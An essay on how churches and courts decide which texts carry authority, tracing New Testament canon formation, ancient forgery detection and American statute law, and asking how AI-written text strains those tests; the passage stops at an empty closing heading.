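# How communities decide which texts carry authority, and what AI-authored texts will test

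## What it means for a text to carry authority

Churches, courts, governments and schools of religious law all treat certain texts as authoritative. Their members believe what such a text teaches, or do what it requires, partly because of its standing among them. Each has needed a way to tell authoritative texts from forgeries and from texts that are merely useful. Scholars study this problem under several names, including canon formation in religious history and the theory of legal sources in jurisprudence. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the problem has also included texts written by AI.

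Some communities care a great deal about who wrote a text, and others hardly at all. An American statute binds people even if a clerk drafted it, and it can stand even if the two houses of Congress voted on different texts. In 2005 the US Senate passed a budget bill under which Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would pay for certain medical equipment for 13 months. A Senate clerk mistakenly changed the 13 to 36 in the copy for the House of Representatives, which passed that version. The clerk then put the 13 back into the final copy, which the presiding officers of both chambers and the President signed. The Constitution requires both houses to approve the same text, so Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to have the act struck down. Edwards (2007), in *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia*, assumed the group's account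 of the facts was true (it was largely undisputed) and still ruled against it, because under a Supreme Court decision of 1892 the presiding officers' signatures settle what Congress passed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutionality of the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005* (2007), every district court that had decided such a challenge to the act had dismissed it, and the Supreme Court had declined to review one of the dismissals.

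The letters of Paul, the first-century missionary whose correspondence makes up much of the New Testament, depend on their writer for authority in a way that the budget act did not depend on its clerk. The oldest known list of New Testament books, a damaged Latin text that Bible Researcher's *The Muratorian Fragment* dates to about 170, mentions letters to the Laodiceans and the Alexandrians, both "forged in Paul's name". The compiler excluded them from the Church because "it is not fitting that gall be mixed with honey". False authorship was not the only charge, since the compiler also thought the letters served a heresy. But such a letter's claim to a hearing came from Paul's name, and without it there was little reason to accept the letter.

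### Authority, authenticity and forgery

A text has *authority* when a community treats it as a reason to believe or obey, beyond the merits of what it says. Philosophers of law call such a reason content-independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003, revised 2022) sets out the strong version, whose best-known defender is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, a legal obligation binds whatever action it requires, and people must set aside their own view of the merits and comply. A driver who thinks the speed limit on an empty road is too low still has a reason to keep to it. Other philosophers hold that a directive creates only a presumption, which a person may sometimes rebut, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that law at its best merely gives people more information to take into account. Experts have a different kind of authority,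 over belief, with no claim to obedience. So authority varies in strength. A fatwa, a qualified scholar's non-binding opinion on a point of Islamic law, has less of it than a tax code, and both have more than a newspaper column.

A *canon* is the list of texts that a community treats as authoritative (the Greek word meant a measuring rod). No official body has to approve it. Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity, remarks that Christians could have a canon without a vote of bishops, just as English professors don't need to vote on the canon of Shakespeare.

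*Authenticity* is a narrower matter and concerns whether a text really comes from the person or body it names as its source. A *forgery* is a text whose author falsely claims to be someone else, usually someone with more authority. Ehrman distinguishes forgery from three other cases. The Gospels of Matthew and Luke name no author, so a later reader who attached the wrong name to them made a mistake, and the writer forged nothing. An author who happens to share a famous person's name has not forged anything either. A scribe who deliberately alters a genuine work commits what Ehrman calls falsification. *Provenance* is the record of where a text came from and who has held it. It is evidence for authenticity, but a genuine letter can turn up without any record, and even a perfect record does not show that a text has any worth.

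Texts have some of these properties without others more often than one might expect. The Muratorian list includes a genuine text without full authority, the *Shepherd* of Hermas, a book of visions and moral teaching. The compiler knew who had written it (Hermas, whose brother was bishop of Rome) and recommended it to readers, but barred it from public reading in church beside the prophets and apostles because Hermas had written it "very recently, in our times".

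The list also contains what looks like the opposite case. Its compiler accepted two letters to Timothy and one to Titus as Paul's and reported that the Church held them sacred. Ehrman counts all three as forgeries, along with nine other books of the New Testament, and *Forgery and Counterforgery* (Ehrman, 2014) says that nearly half of the New Testament's books make a false claim about their author. More conservative scholars defend Paul's authorship of several of the disputed letters. Ehrman's twelve cases also vary. The Letter to the Hebrews names no author, but when a reader pointed this out, Ehrman answered that its closing mention of Timothy may be there to make readers think of Paul. Even if Ehrman is right about all twelve, the letters to Timothy are still in the Bibles of all the major churches, and Christians still cite them on who may teach and lead. Ehrman also says that the church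 leaders who settled the list sincerely believed that apostles had written these books. On this account, the forgeries entered the canon because nobody with influence detected them, and by the time scholars did, the books' authority no longer depended on the claim that apostles had written them.

For a statute, the source that must be authentic is the legislature. The clerk's identity does not matter, and even the clerk's error turned out not to matter, but a forged signature of the Speaker of the House presumably would, because the signature ties the text to Congress.

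### Five grounds of authority

The reasons communities give for a text's authority fall into five groups. This grouping makes it easier to compare cases that share very little vocabulary, though no church or court drew it up in this form.

*Origin* is who wrote the text and when. *Transmission* is how it reached its present readers. Muslim scholars made this central when they judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad by the isnad, the chain of named people who had passed each report on. *Content* is what the text says. *Reception* is who uses it and how widely. *Adoption* happens when a body with the power to do so enacts, approves or signs it.

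Historians identify four tests, called the criteria of canonicity, in the early Christian debates over which books to accept. Apostolic origin meant that an apostle, or a close associate of one, had written the book. Antiquity meant that it dated from the beginnings of the Christian movement. Orthodoxy meant that its teaching agreed with what the churches already believed to be the true faith. Widespread use meant that churches in many places read it. How far church leaders followed these tests, and how far the tests justified choices already made, is a question for the history of the New Testament.

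Apostolic origin and antiquity are both tests of a text's origin, while orthodoxy is a test of its content and widespread use a test of its reception. Spellman, in *How Were Biblical Books Recognized by the Earliest Churches?*, explains antiquity as age relative to the time of the apostles, so it mainly tests whether the writer could have known the apostles or people close to them. Ehrman, in *How and When Did Christians Decide*, therefore concludes that a good, well-informed and entirely true book written last year could not have become scripture.

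That leaves transmission and adoption without a criterion of their own. Transmission mattered indirectly, since early Christians could not analyze handwriting or date papyrus and relied, as Ehrman notes, on oral traditions about authorship. Adoption came very late. By Ehrman's account, the New Testament was decided by a consensus that had emerged by about the early fifth century, not by a council vote. The Roman Catholic Church made its list of the whole Bible official at the Council of Trent in the sixteenth century, over a thousand years after most of the list was settled. With American statutes, adoption comes first and can exclude the other evidence. In the 1892 case, importers who objected to a tariff used the printed records of Congress to argue that the signed act lacked a section that both houses had passed. The Supreme Court would not let those records count against the signed text.

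Content is the most awkward of the five. The philosopher Friedman argued in 1973, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if people can recognise an authoritative utterance only by judging whether its contents deserve acceptance, then authority is no different from advice or persuasion. Raz argued similarly that law must be identifiable from its sources alone, such as enactments, court decisions and customs. If this is right, content cannot be the whole basis of a text's authority, but it can still rule texts out. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied to Raz that a moral test might work as a necessary condition for law without reopening every question that the law is there to settle. Orthodoxy seems to have worked roughly like that in the early Church. The Church rejected heretical books, but orthodoxy alone did not make a book scripture, as the *Shepherd*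 shows.

### Text from a language model

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train a model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Given a request, the model extends the text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is after the preceding text. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to copy a source or keep track of which training texts shaped a given sentence. A system that searches the web can list the pages it consulted,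 which gives readers a partial record of its sources.

An *AI-authored text* is one whose wording came mainly from a language model, whoever prompted, edited or signed it. Deciding which texts qualify takes some judgement, because machine help comes in degrees. A program may only correct the spelling in something a person wrote. It may do more, such as rewriting a paragraph for tone, translating a document, or turning a person's notes into a draft that the person then revises. At the far end, someone types a one-line request and publishes the output unread.

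The European Union has tried to write rules for this range, and its drafters had trouble with text that falls in the middle. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark or label certain machine-made content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the first draft of the accompanying code of practice sorted published text into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final code of June 2026 dropped that scheme, although it still offers one icon for fully generated content and another for modified content. The line is easier to draw for light uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt grammar and spell-checking from the marking duty, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act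 update* adds that they also exempt machine translations. Exempting translations fits a rule about whether the substance has changed, but it fits less well with communities whose disputes can depend on a single word, because the model chooses every word of a machine translation and so the wording is AI-authored.

Under the AI Act, a publisher may leave the label off an AI-written text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone bears editorial responsibility. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which discusses the draft guidelines, says that the reviewer must have relevant expertise and examine the substance, not just check the spelling or give a cursory sign-off. Under the final code, Freshfields notes, the publisher must identify the responsible person and document its review arrangements, but need not record each review. A publisher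 that adopts an AI-written text can therefore omit the label only if the text has been reviewed, whereas American judges who apply the 1892 rule never ask whether the Speaker read the bill before signing it.

Unedited AI text fits badly with most of the five grounds because it has no author in the old sense. The person who requested it did not choose the words, and the program that chose them holds no office, witnessed nothing and cannot answer for what it wrote. Anonymous texts are not new. According to Ehrman, the Gospels seem to have circulated without names until Irenaeus, a bishop writing around 180, attached the ones still in use. But readers then could suppose that a particular person had written each one, and could learn from tradition who it was, whereas unedited AI text has no such person behind it.

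An AI-authored text is also always recent, so it would fail the early Christian rule however true it was. A model trained on ancient writings may pass on ancient teaching, but then the authority belongs to those writings, and a reader would do better to go to them. The text has no chain of transmitters either, only a computation that produced it. Watermarks and signed metadata can sometimes show that a particular program produced a file, but that only establishes how the file was made and is a poor substitute for a line of witnesses.

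Imitation weakens the tests of style and content. A short letter to the Laodiceans survives in many Latin manuscripts, and the nineteenth-century editor Samuel Tregelles described it as a patchwork of phrases from Paul's genuine letters. Whoever assembled it had to know Paul's letters well, and that work produced only one letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has seen enough English Romantic poetry to write more in a similar style. A model can do the same for any author or institution with enough surviving prose. A user can also ask for a text that agrees with a given creed, so testing for orthodoxy filters out much less than it did.

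Producing texts in large numbers makes reception weaker evidence of authority. Ehrman says the New Testament became fixed partly because scribes would copy only some texts as scripture. Copying by hand was slow, so if a book existed in many copies, many people had thought it worth the labour. A model can produce thousands of texts in an afternoon, along with commentaries and citations that would make any of them look well used.

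At least formally, AI authorship affects adoption less than it affects the other grounds for a text's authority. A legislature can enact a bill drafted by a model just as it can one drafted by a clerk, and on the reasoning of the 2007 ruling a federal court would have no reason to ask which it was. But relying on the signature means assuming that someone in the legislature knows what the text says, and the number of drafts can now grow much faster than the number of people available to read them.

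## How the New Testament books were chosen

The early churches had no presiding officer who could settle a text by signing it. Christian writers argued about individual books for some three centuries, and many of their arguments survive because Eusebius (about 260 to 339), bishop of Caesarea in Palestine, copied them out. He had a large library. *The Church History of Eusebius* follows Christianity from its beginnings to his own lifetime and quotes older writers at length.

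### Eusebius's catalogue

In the third book of his *Ecclesiastical History*, Eusebius sorted Christian writings into four groups. He accepted the four Gospels, Acts, the letters of Paul, one letter of John and one of Peter. He listed the letters of James and Jude, a second letter of Peter and two more of John as disputed, though many people recognised them. He rejected the *Shepherd* of Hermas, the Acts of Paul, the Apocalypse of Peter, the Letter of Barnabas and the Teachings of the Apostles (a short manual of church practice), but did not call them heretical. He wanted nobody to read the books in the fourth group, which included Gospels under the names of Peter, Thomas and Matthias, and Acts of Andrew and of John.

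Eusebius listed Revelation among both the accepted books and the rejected ones, each time on the condition that this seemed proper. A nineteenth-century editor of the English translation thought that Eusebius was recording trends, with the disputed books gaining acceptance and the rejected ones losing it. On this reading, Revelation fitted neither trend because it had won acceptance early and attracted doubts recently, so Eusebius listed it under both possible outcomes.

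Eusebius gave three reasons for rejecting the heretical books: no writer in the line of church authors had thought them worth mentioning, their style was unlike that of the apostles, and their ideas were so far from orthodox belief that heretics must have made them up.

Eusebius used the silence of earlier writers against other books too. The reasoning was that writers in the next few generations would have cited or mentioned a real letter from an apostle. This test works well against a recent forgery but poorly against an old one, since respected writers could have been citing a letter forged in 120 by the year 180. Eusebius also overstated the silence. He wrote that no church writer, "ancient or modern", had drawn on the Acts, Gospel, Preaching or Apocalypse attributed to Peter. His editor points out that Clement of Alexandria, a Christian teacher who wrote around 200, had commented on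 the Apocalypse of Peter, and that Eusebius says so himself elsewhere. Eusebius also can't have meant that no one had mentioned these books, because he quotes a bishop of Antioch who wrote a treatise on the Gospel of Peter after the church at Rhossus had been reading it.

The test of style needs a sample that everyone agrees is genuine. The test of doctrine assumes that the apostles taught what Eusebius's own church taught. Followers of a rival teacher would have disputed that, so the test could reassure people who were already orthodox but could hardly persuade anyone else.

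### Five books and the reasons people gave

Eusebius could easily rule out the heretical books. The four criteria (apostolic origin, antiquity, orthodoxy and widespread use) were harder to apply to books that orthodox Christians liked. The table covers five of these books and ends with the list that Athanasius, bishop of Alexandria, wrote in 367, which has the same 27 books as modern New Testaments.

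| Book | Author and date | Teaching | Use | In the list of 367? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shepherd* of Hermas | A bishop of Rome's brother wrote it "very recently" | Good for instructing beginners | Some churches read it publicly | No, though newcomers could read it |
| Hebrews | Names no author; the church of Rome denied that Paul wrote it | Not the main issue | Wide, especially in the East | Yes |
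| 2 Peter | Early elders treated only one letter as Peter's | "Profitable to many" | Christians studied it beside the scriptures | Yes |
| Revelation | Someone called John, perhaps not the apostle | Some found it senseless, others found a hidden meaning | Many held it "in high esteem" | Yes |
| 1 Clement | Tradition named Clement of Rome, who was not an apostle | Not the main issue | Eusebius once listed it with disputed books | No, nor among the books for newcomers |

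The Muratorian fragment excludes the *Shepherd*, which it attributes to a brother of Bishop Pius, because it was written too late. Eusebius reported that some people ascribed the book to the Hermas whom Paul greets at the end of his letter to the Romans, which would have made its author a contemporary of the apostles. He still left it out of the acknowledged books, explaining that other people disputed it.

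Hebrews had the opposite problem, since few Christians wanted to exclude it but its author was unknown. Eusebius counted it among Paul's fourteen letters but admitted that the church of Rome did not. Its defenders had to explain why it doesn't sound like Paul. Clement of Alexandria proposed that Paul had written it in Hebrew and Luke had translated it. Origen, a third-century Christian scholar, thought the ideas were probably Paul's and the wording that of someone who had written down what he heard. Tertullian, in North Africa, attributed the letter to Paul's companion Barnabas. All these theories kept the book close to an apostle, even if he hadn't written it himself.

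The evidence for 2 Peter was weaker. Eusebius reported that the tradition he had received did not count the letter as canonical, though many people had found it useful. His editor found no proof that anyone knew the letter before the third century.

Eusebius left 1 Clement, a letter from the church at Rome to the church at Corinth, out of his catalogue without giving a reason. Scholars traditionally date it to the late first century, earlier than most critics date 2 Peter. The editor found none of the proposed explanations satisfactory and called the omission an oversight. The question of canonicity may also not have arisen in the same way for a letter by a known church leader who claimed no apostle's authority, but that doesn't explain why Eusebius called 1 Clement disputed elsewhere.

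### Dionysius on the Greek of Revelation

Dionysius, bishop of Alexandria in the mid-third century, used the text of Revelation to work out which John had written it, and Eusebius preserves long extracts from his argument. Some earlier critics had gone through the book chapter by chapter, called it meaningless, and said that the heretic Cerinthus had put John's name on it. Cerinthus taught that Christ would rule an earthly kingdom full of eating, drinking and sex. Dionysius would not reject the book, because many Christians valued it, and he supposed it had a deeper meaning that he could not grasp.

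Dionysius of Alexandria accepted that a holy and inspired man named John wrote Revelation. But he doubted that this John was the apostle, the son of Zebedee, who he believed had written John's Gospel and the First Letter of John.

He began with how the writers refer to themselves. The Gospel and the First Letter do not name their authors, and even the two short letters under John's name say only "the elder". Revelation names its author at the start and repeats the name. But its author never calls himself the disciple whom Jesus loved, the brother of James, or an eyewitness of Jesus's life, as the apostle might have done if he wanted readers to know him.

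Dionysius then looked for another John. He said that many Christians took the apostle's name, just as many families in his own day named children Paul or Peter. He considered John Mark, who appears in Acts, but ruled him out because Mark had turned back before Paul's party entered Asia, the Roman province where Revelation is set. He settled on some other John from that province, since people said Ephesus had two tombs bearing the name.

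He then compared their vocabulary. The Gospel opens "In the beginning was the Word", and the letter opens in much the same way. Both often return to life, light, truth, grace, joy, the judgment and the commandment to love one another. He found hardly a syllable in common between these two and Revelation. He added that the letter and Revelation never allude to each other, whereas Paul hints at his visions in his letters.

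His last argument was about grammar. He said the Gospel and the letter are written in correct, even elegant Greek, while Revelation has barbarous idioms and some outright mistakes. He didn't list the mistakes because he didn't want anyone to think he was mocking the book.

Dionysius made a good argument that the Gospel and Revelation had different authors, though he overstated the difference in vocabulary (Revelation also calls Christ the Word of God). His argument is weaker on which author was the apostle, because he assumed that the apostle wrote the Gospel. If he was wrong, the differences between the books would leave Revelation's authorship open. Eusebius's editor notes that tradition until then had been almost unanimous that the apostle wrote Revelation, and that theologians in Alexandria disliked its material picture of Christ's kingdom. Dionysius may therefore also have had a motive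 for attributing the book to a lesser John, since it would then carry less weight against those theologians.

Dionysius still accepted Revelation as inspired, though he thought someone other than an apostle wrote it. The editor thinks this reasoning should have led him to drop it from the canon, as Christians had dropped the *Shepherd*. After Dionysius, doubts about the book spread in the eastern churches, and Eusebius shared them, but it stayed in the canon.

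### Athanasius's list and the lists that differed

Every year Athanasius sent the churches of Egypt a letter announcing the date of Easter. Brakke (2010) notes in *A New Fragment of Athanasius's Thirty-Ninth Festal Letter* that the letter for 367 contains the first surviving list of exactly the 27 books of the New Testament. Athanasius worried that simple people would read apocryphal books because their titles resembled those of the true ones.

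In the translation given in Early Church Texts' *Athanasius' 39th Festal Letter*, Athanasius does not argue for any individual book. He says only that the books had been "handed down, and accredited as Divine", and he forbids anyone to add to them or take from them. He names a few other works that newcomers to the faith may read, including the *Shepherd* and the Teaching of the Apostles. He says the apocryphal books are inventions of heretics, who give them false dates to make them seem ancient. If he was right, forgers had learned that age helped give a text authority.

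Athanasius's list did not win universal acceptance even in Egypt during his lifetime, according to the biblical scholar Lee Martin McDonald, quoted by Scriptural Mormonism (2024). A council at Hippo in North Africa admitted 2 Peter in 393. Churches also went on reading some books that Athanasius had left out. According to Eusebius's editor, the church historian Sozomen reported readings of the Apocalypse of Peter at Easter, and a later list under the name of Nicephorus put both it and Revelation among the disputed books. The Assyrian Church of the East still does not recognise 2 Peter, 2 and 3 John, Jude or Revelation, so its New Testament has 22 books.

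The Muratorian fragment contains another divergent list. Its compiler accepted Revelation, the Wisdom of Solomon (which many Christians place in the Old Testament) and the Apocalypse of Peter. He adds that some would not allow the Apocalypse of Peter to be read in church (Bible Researcher translation). The surviving text does not mention Hebrews, James or either letter of Peter. The list may record choices made in Rome around 170, but scholars disagree about when and where the compiler wrote.

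### The date of the Muratorian fragment

The fragment survives in a single manuscript in Milan, copied in the seventh or eighth century, in Latin so poor that translators have to guess at some phrases. Schnabel (2014), in *The Muratorian Fragment: The State of Research*, reports that scholars generally agree the original was in Greek. He also accepts a linguistic study that dates the Latin translation to the late fourth century or possibly the early fifth. The date of the original depends mainly on the compiler's statement that the *Shepherd* was written "in our times", while Pius was bishop of Rome (about 142 to 157). Taken literally, this means the compiler wrote within living memory of Pius.

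Albert Sundberg, an American scholar, challenged this second-century date from 1965 onwards, and Geoffrey Hahneman developed the case in a 1992 book. They placed the list in the East in the fourth century, and took "our times" to mean the whole age since the apostles, not the compiler's own lifetime. Hahneman added that nearly all other catalogues of New Testament books come from the fourth century, so a second-century one would be unusual. Hill (1995), in *The Debate Over the Muratorian Fragment and the Development of the Canon*, explains that scholars who think the canon formed late have to redate the fragment, because its traditional date implies a canon far more developed than their theory allows.

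Clare Rothschild, an American New Testament scholar, has proposed that the list in the Muratorian Fragment is a fake, first in an article, *The Muratorian Fragment as Roman Fake* (2018), and then in a book, *The Muratorian Fragment* (2022). In her view, someone invented the connection with Pius's time to give a later opinion about the canon a respectable second-century precedent. She points out that no independent writer mentions a second-century Greek original. The fragment also shares some lines with Chromatius, a bishop of Aquileia in the late fourth century, and 24 lines with four medieval manuscripts that contain prologues to Paul's letters. She argues that the fragment's writer generally took this material from sources, and that his anachronisms and mistakes reveal the forgery. Watson (2025), in *Eusebius and the Biographical Logic of the New Testament Canon*, quotes her conclusion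 that he worked in northern Italy in the late fourth century and was either Ambrosiaster, an unidentified commentator on Paul, or someone who knew Ambrosiaster's works.

Much of this depends on who copied whom. Bruce Metzger, whose translation and notes Bible Researcher reproduces, thought that Chromatius had used the fragment. If so, the Latin text existed by about 400, which is consistent with a second-century original. The contents of the list also count against forgery. A forger who wanted a precedent for the late fourth-century canon had little reason to omit Hebrews, James and both letters of Peter, although a careless copyist may have lost some lines.

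Christophe Guignard, a scholar at Strasbourg, replied to Rothschild's article in *The Muratorian Fragment as a Late Antique Fake?* (2019), noting that the settings she had suggested for the fragment ranged from the fourth century to the eighth or even the ninth. In her book, Rothschild thanked him for his list of errors and corrected them, but kept her theory. She had estimated in the article that scholars were about equally divided between placing the fragment in second-century Rome and in the fourth-century East, but defenders of the early date usually describe it as the consensus. Guignard helped organise a conference on the fragment at the University of Strasbourg in December 2023, so the argument is evidently still going on.

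### Did the criteria do the deciding?

Many accounts present the criteria as tests that the churches applied to candidate books. Probably the best evidence for this is the *Shepherd*, which the Muratorian compiler recommended but excluded as too recent. The Apocalypse of Peter also supports it. Eusebius's editor says that it gradually fell out of the canon after people came to regard it as spurious. Both books had many readers but lost their place because of questions about their origin. If the Muratorian fragment is late, the *Shepherd* is evidence about the fourth century rather than the second, but even a forger must have expected readers to accept "too recent" as a reason.

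Other evidence suggests that the criteria mostly justified books that Christians were already using. The Muratorian compiler defends books whose place nobody in his circle seems to have questioned. To explain why all churches should read letters that Paul wrote to particular towns, he says that Paul wrote by name to seven churches, as John did in Revelation, and that seven stands for the one Church spread over the whole earth. He also says that John wrote his Gospel after his companions had fasted with him for three days and the apostle Andrew had received a revelation. This story makes more sense as an explanation for people who already revered the book than as a reason for choosing it.

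Hebrews fits this pattern too. Eusebius's editor argued that the early Church had cared little about apostolic authorship as a criterion, and that it came to matter more over time. In his view, the belief that Paul wrote Hebrews spread mainly because churches were already using the letter and had seldom seriously questioned its standing.

Michael Kruger, an American New Testament scholar and conservative Protestant, gives four objections to the word "criteria" in *Why I Don't Prefer the Phrase "Criteria of Canonicity"* (2018). First, the word suggests that people can judge the books by a neutral outside standard, but if the canon is God's word, there is no higher standard. Second, it suggests that the Church picked the books, and Kruger sees no sign of a choice for most of them. He borrows a friend's comparison that asking why Christians chose the four Gospels is like asking why someone chose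 their parents. Third, the criteria do not work separately. Orthodoxy alone, for example, would not exclude the *Shepherd*. Kruger thinks only apostolic origin reliably picks out the right books. Fourth, nobody explains where the criteria came from, and if the answer is that early Christians used them, one can ask why early Christians were right. He prefers to speak of "attributes" of canonical books, and accepts that Christians learn what these are from the books themselves.

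A historian can accept the point about the Gospels without sharing Kruger's theology, since no record survives of a vote or competition that they won. But his claim about God's word will persuade only readers who already believe it. The attributes also raise a version of his last question, because a reader still needs some reason to trust the books from which the attributes come. Kruger concedes that the Church did in a sense pick some of the smaller, disputed books, and most of the recorded arguments are about those books.

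Eusebius is the best witness for those books, but scholars disagree about what he was doing in his catalogue. The nineteenth-century editor held that Eusebius wrote it purely as a historian, recording what the orthodox churches accepted and applying no other criterion. On this view, *notha*, the Greek word for the rejected books, means only "uncanonical" there and does not imply anything about who wrote them.

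Watson thinks this reading comes from taking the catalogue out of its context. Eusebius introduces it as a summary of what he has already written, which is largely lives of the apostles. He tells how each one died or grew old and then says which writings were really his. After describing the killing of James, the brother of Jesus, he says that people should regard the letter under James's name as spurious because few early writers mention it, although most churches read it. After Peter's story, he accepts only one of the six works under Peter's name. Watson thinks the main question throughout is whether an apostle wrote or sponsored the book. The accepted books depend on four men: Matthew, John, Peter (who vouched for Mark) and Paul (who vouched for Luke).

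Watson traces the test of origin to Greek biography. Diogenes Laertius, who wrote lives of the philosophers in the third century, also listed their works and noted the fakes. He reports that some people thought Thales had written nothing, and he records an arrangement of Plato's genuine dialogues into 36 works, along with ten that scholars generally thought spurious. Eusebius uses the same verb for "spurious" as Diogenes does. A biographer had to get the bibliography right because the writings were part of the life. If Watson is correct, the test was not a Christian invention or a later excuse, and Eusebius applied it against books that most churches were using.

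The parallel is persuasive, but it does not show that authorship decided which books were chosen. Eusebius thought James was spurious, yet he placed it with the disputed books that many recognised, above the *Shepherd* and the Apocalypse of Peter, apparently because it was widely used. By Watson's count, Eusebius's proposed New Testament had 21 books, leaving out Revelation and five short letters (James, 2 Peter, 2 and 3 John, and Jude). Athanasius's list from the year 367 includes all six.

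It is not obvious why 2 Peter was accepted and the Apocalypse of Peter was not, since both claimed Peter as their author and Eusebius doubted both. Part of the reason may be that 2 Peter belonged to a set. Watson points out that the five doubtful letters were among the seven Catholic Epistles, which already had that title as a group and which most churches read. Rejecting one letter meant breaking up the set, whereas the Apocalypse of Peter could be left out on its own. In the sixteenth century Martin Luther again questioned Hebrews, James, Jude and Revelation. He moved them to the end of his New Testament but did not take them out.

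## Forged Christian writings and how they were detected

Around 190 Serapion, bishop of Antioch, visited Rhossus, a town on the Syrian coast, and found its Christians quarrelling over a Gospel attributed to Peter. He had not read the book, but by his own account he told them that if this was all they were arguing about, they could go on reading it. Eusebius, who wanted nobody to read the Gospel of Peter, copied out extracts from that account.

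Serapion changed his mind when he heard that some of the readers held heretical views. He got a copy through successors of the group that had first used it, whom he called Docetae, and read it. Docetism usually means the belief that Christ only seemed to have a body, though Eusebius's editor notes that this sect apparently believed in a real one. Serapion judged that most of the book agreed with true doctrine but that someone had added to it, and he listed the additions for the people of Rhossus. Eusebius did not copy the list. James (1924), in *The Apocryphal New Testament*, found only three mentions of the book in the church writers. Archaeologists dug up part of an untitled Gospel in an Egyptian cemetery in 1886, and according to Ehrman, scholars recognised it because it fitted Eusebius's description so well.

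Serapion also gave a general rule that Christians receive the apostles as they would receive Christ but reject writings falsely under their names, "knowing that such were not handed down to us". He was judging writings by whether earlier Christians had passed them down. He could have applied this test on his first visit, since he presumably knew then that Antioch had no tradition of a Gospel by Peter, but he applied it only after the readers' beliefs had alarmed him. False authorship gave him a reason to reject the book, but it doesn't seem to have prompted him to investigate it.

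### The presbyter who loved Paul

Tertullian reports a forger's confession in *On Baptism*, written around 200 (English translation at Bibliothek der Kirchenväter). He was arguing that women may not baptise. Some Christians cited Thecla, a follower of Paul who baptises herself and goes out to teach. Tertullian replied that a presbyter (a church elder) in the province of Asia had made up the book about her, thinking it would add to Paul's fame. After his conviction, the presbyter confessed that he had done it "from love of Paul" and lost his office. A note in the online library CCEL identifies the book as the Acts of Paul and Thecla and gives Tertullian's Latin verb for the loss of office, *decessisse*, which could also mean that the presbyter stepped down.

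Tertullian does not explain how the forger was caught, and he does not rely on the confession alone. He next argues, in lines reproduced by IntraText, that Paul would hardly have let a woman teach and baptise when he had not even let women learn too boldly. This argument depends on knowing which letters are Paul's. The command to silence that Tertullian quotes comes from 1 Corinthians, which nearly all scholars accept as genuine, although some think a scribe added those verses. The plainest ban on women teaching is in 1 Timothy, which most scholars think Paul did not write. If they are right, the Church rejected the book that let women teach but kept a letter forbidding it that was also false.

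### A greeting in Paul's own hand

The New Testament contains an earlier complaint about forgery. In 2 Thessalonians the writer begs his readers not to panic over any letter supposedly from him announcing that the day of the Lord has come. At the end he adds a greeting in his own handwriting and says this is his mark in every letter.

The precaution made sense because Paul dictated letters. One secretary, Tertius, greets the readers of Romans in his own name. If Paul wrote the last few lines himself, a church that already had one of his letters could compare the handwriting. But this helped only people who held the original. Copyists wrote out the whole letter in their own hand, so readers of the copies couldn't check Paul's handwriting.

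Scholars dispute whether Paul wrote 2 Thessalonians. It closely follows the wording of 1 Thessalonians but differs on the end of the world, saying it cannot come until certain events have happened. Sceptics also find the closing greeting suspicious, because it is said to be in Paul's own handwriting and 1 Thessalonians has no such greeting. Defenders answer that Paul may have written the last lines of that letter himself without mentioning it. In both cases, the writer expected his readers to care whether a letter really came from Paul. Either Paul himself objected to forged letters, or a forger knew that readers would object and tried to reassure them.

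### Salvian's excuses

The fullest ancient defence of writing under a false name comes from Salvian, a priest of Marseille. In the late 430s he published *To the Church* under the name of Timothy, Paul's companion. The tract attacked Christians, including priests and bishops, who left their money to rich relatives and strangers instead of the poor. Salonius, a bishop and Salvian's former pupil, seems to have guessed the author quickly. According to an account that the blogger Roger Pearse reproduces in *Closing the brothels*, Salonius feared that people might take the tract for an apocryphal work of the apostle Timothy, and he demanded an explanation.

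Salvian's reply survives as his ninth letter, and *Salvian, Letter 9, to Salonius* (Pearse, 2013) translates it in full. Salvian refers to the author in the third person throughout and never admits that he wrote the tract himself. He says that the tract plainly deals with matters of his own day, which should clear it of suspicion of being apocryphal. He adds that readers benefit from a book's contents, not from the name on it.

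Salvian then explains why the author did not use his own name. The author was humble, and Christ told people to do good in secret. He also feared being ignored, "lest the insignificance of his person detract authority from his salutary statements", because, Salvian complains, people of the day care less about what they read than about who wrote it. Salvian says the author, who was so scrupulous that he feared even white lies, chose the name Timothy, Greek for "honour of God", by following the example of Luke, who had addressed his two books to Theophilus, "love of God".

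These excuses don't fit together well. If names are useless to readers, Salvian had no reason to borrow one. He answers that names ought not to matter but do, which amounts to admitting that he wanted the authority of a better name. Humility would explain an anonymous tract, but not one under the name of an apostle's companion. No reader could have guessed the play on "honour of God" without being told.

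Ehrman, quoted in Pearse's *Two opinions on Salvian's Letter 9*, reads the letter as Salvian's self-serving justification after a bishop caught him forging. A passage quoted on the religion website Patheos instead reads Salvian's claim as a defence of a completely transparent fiction that deceived nobody, though its author grants that the defence may not have fully convinced. The later history of the tract, *Ad Ecclesiam*, doesn't support the idea of a transparent fiction. Gennadius, another writer from Marseille, listed works against avarice under Salvian's own name around 470, as Pearse (2013) shows in *Some notes on the transmission of Salvian's "Ad Ecclesiam" and Letter 9*, and the explanatory letter survived prefixed to the tract. Even so, an editor near Basel printed the tract in 1528 as the work of a Bishop Timotheus, according to CCEL.

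A false version of the letter is now online. The Roman Letters website's *Letter 9* (2026) is an "AI-assisted translation" in which Salvian writes to Timothy himself, admits using his name and asks his forgiveness. None of this is in the real letter. The site's compilers say that nobody has peer-reviewed the translation and that they have no Latin text for it. Readers who have the 1947 translation can quickly spot the substitution, but others have only that notice to warn them.

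### Would the first readers have minded?

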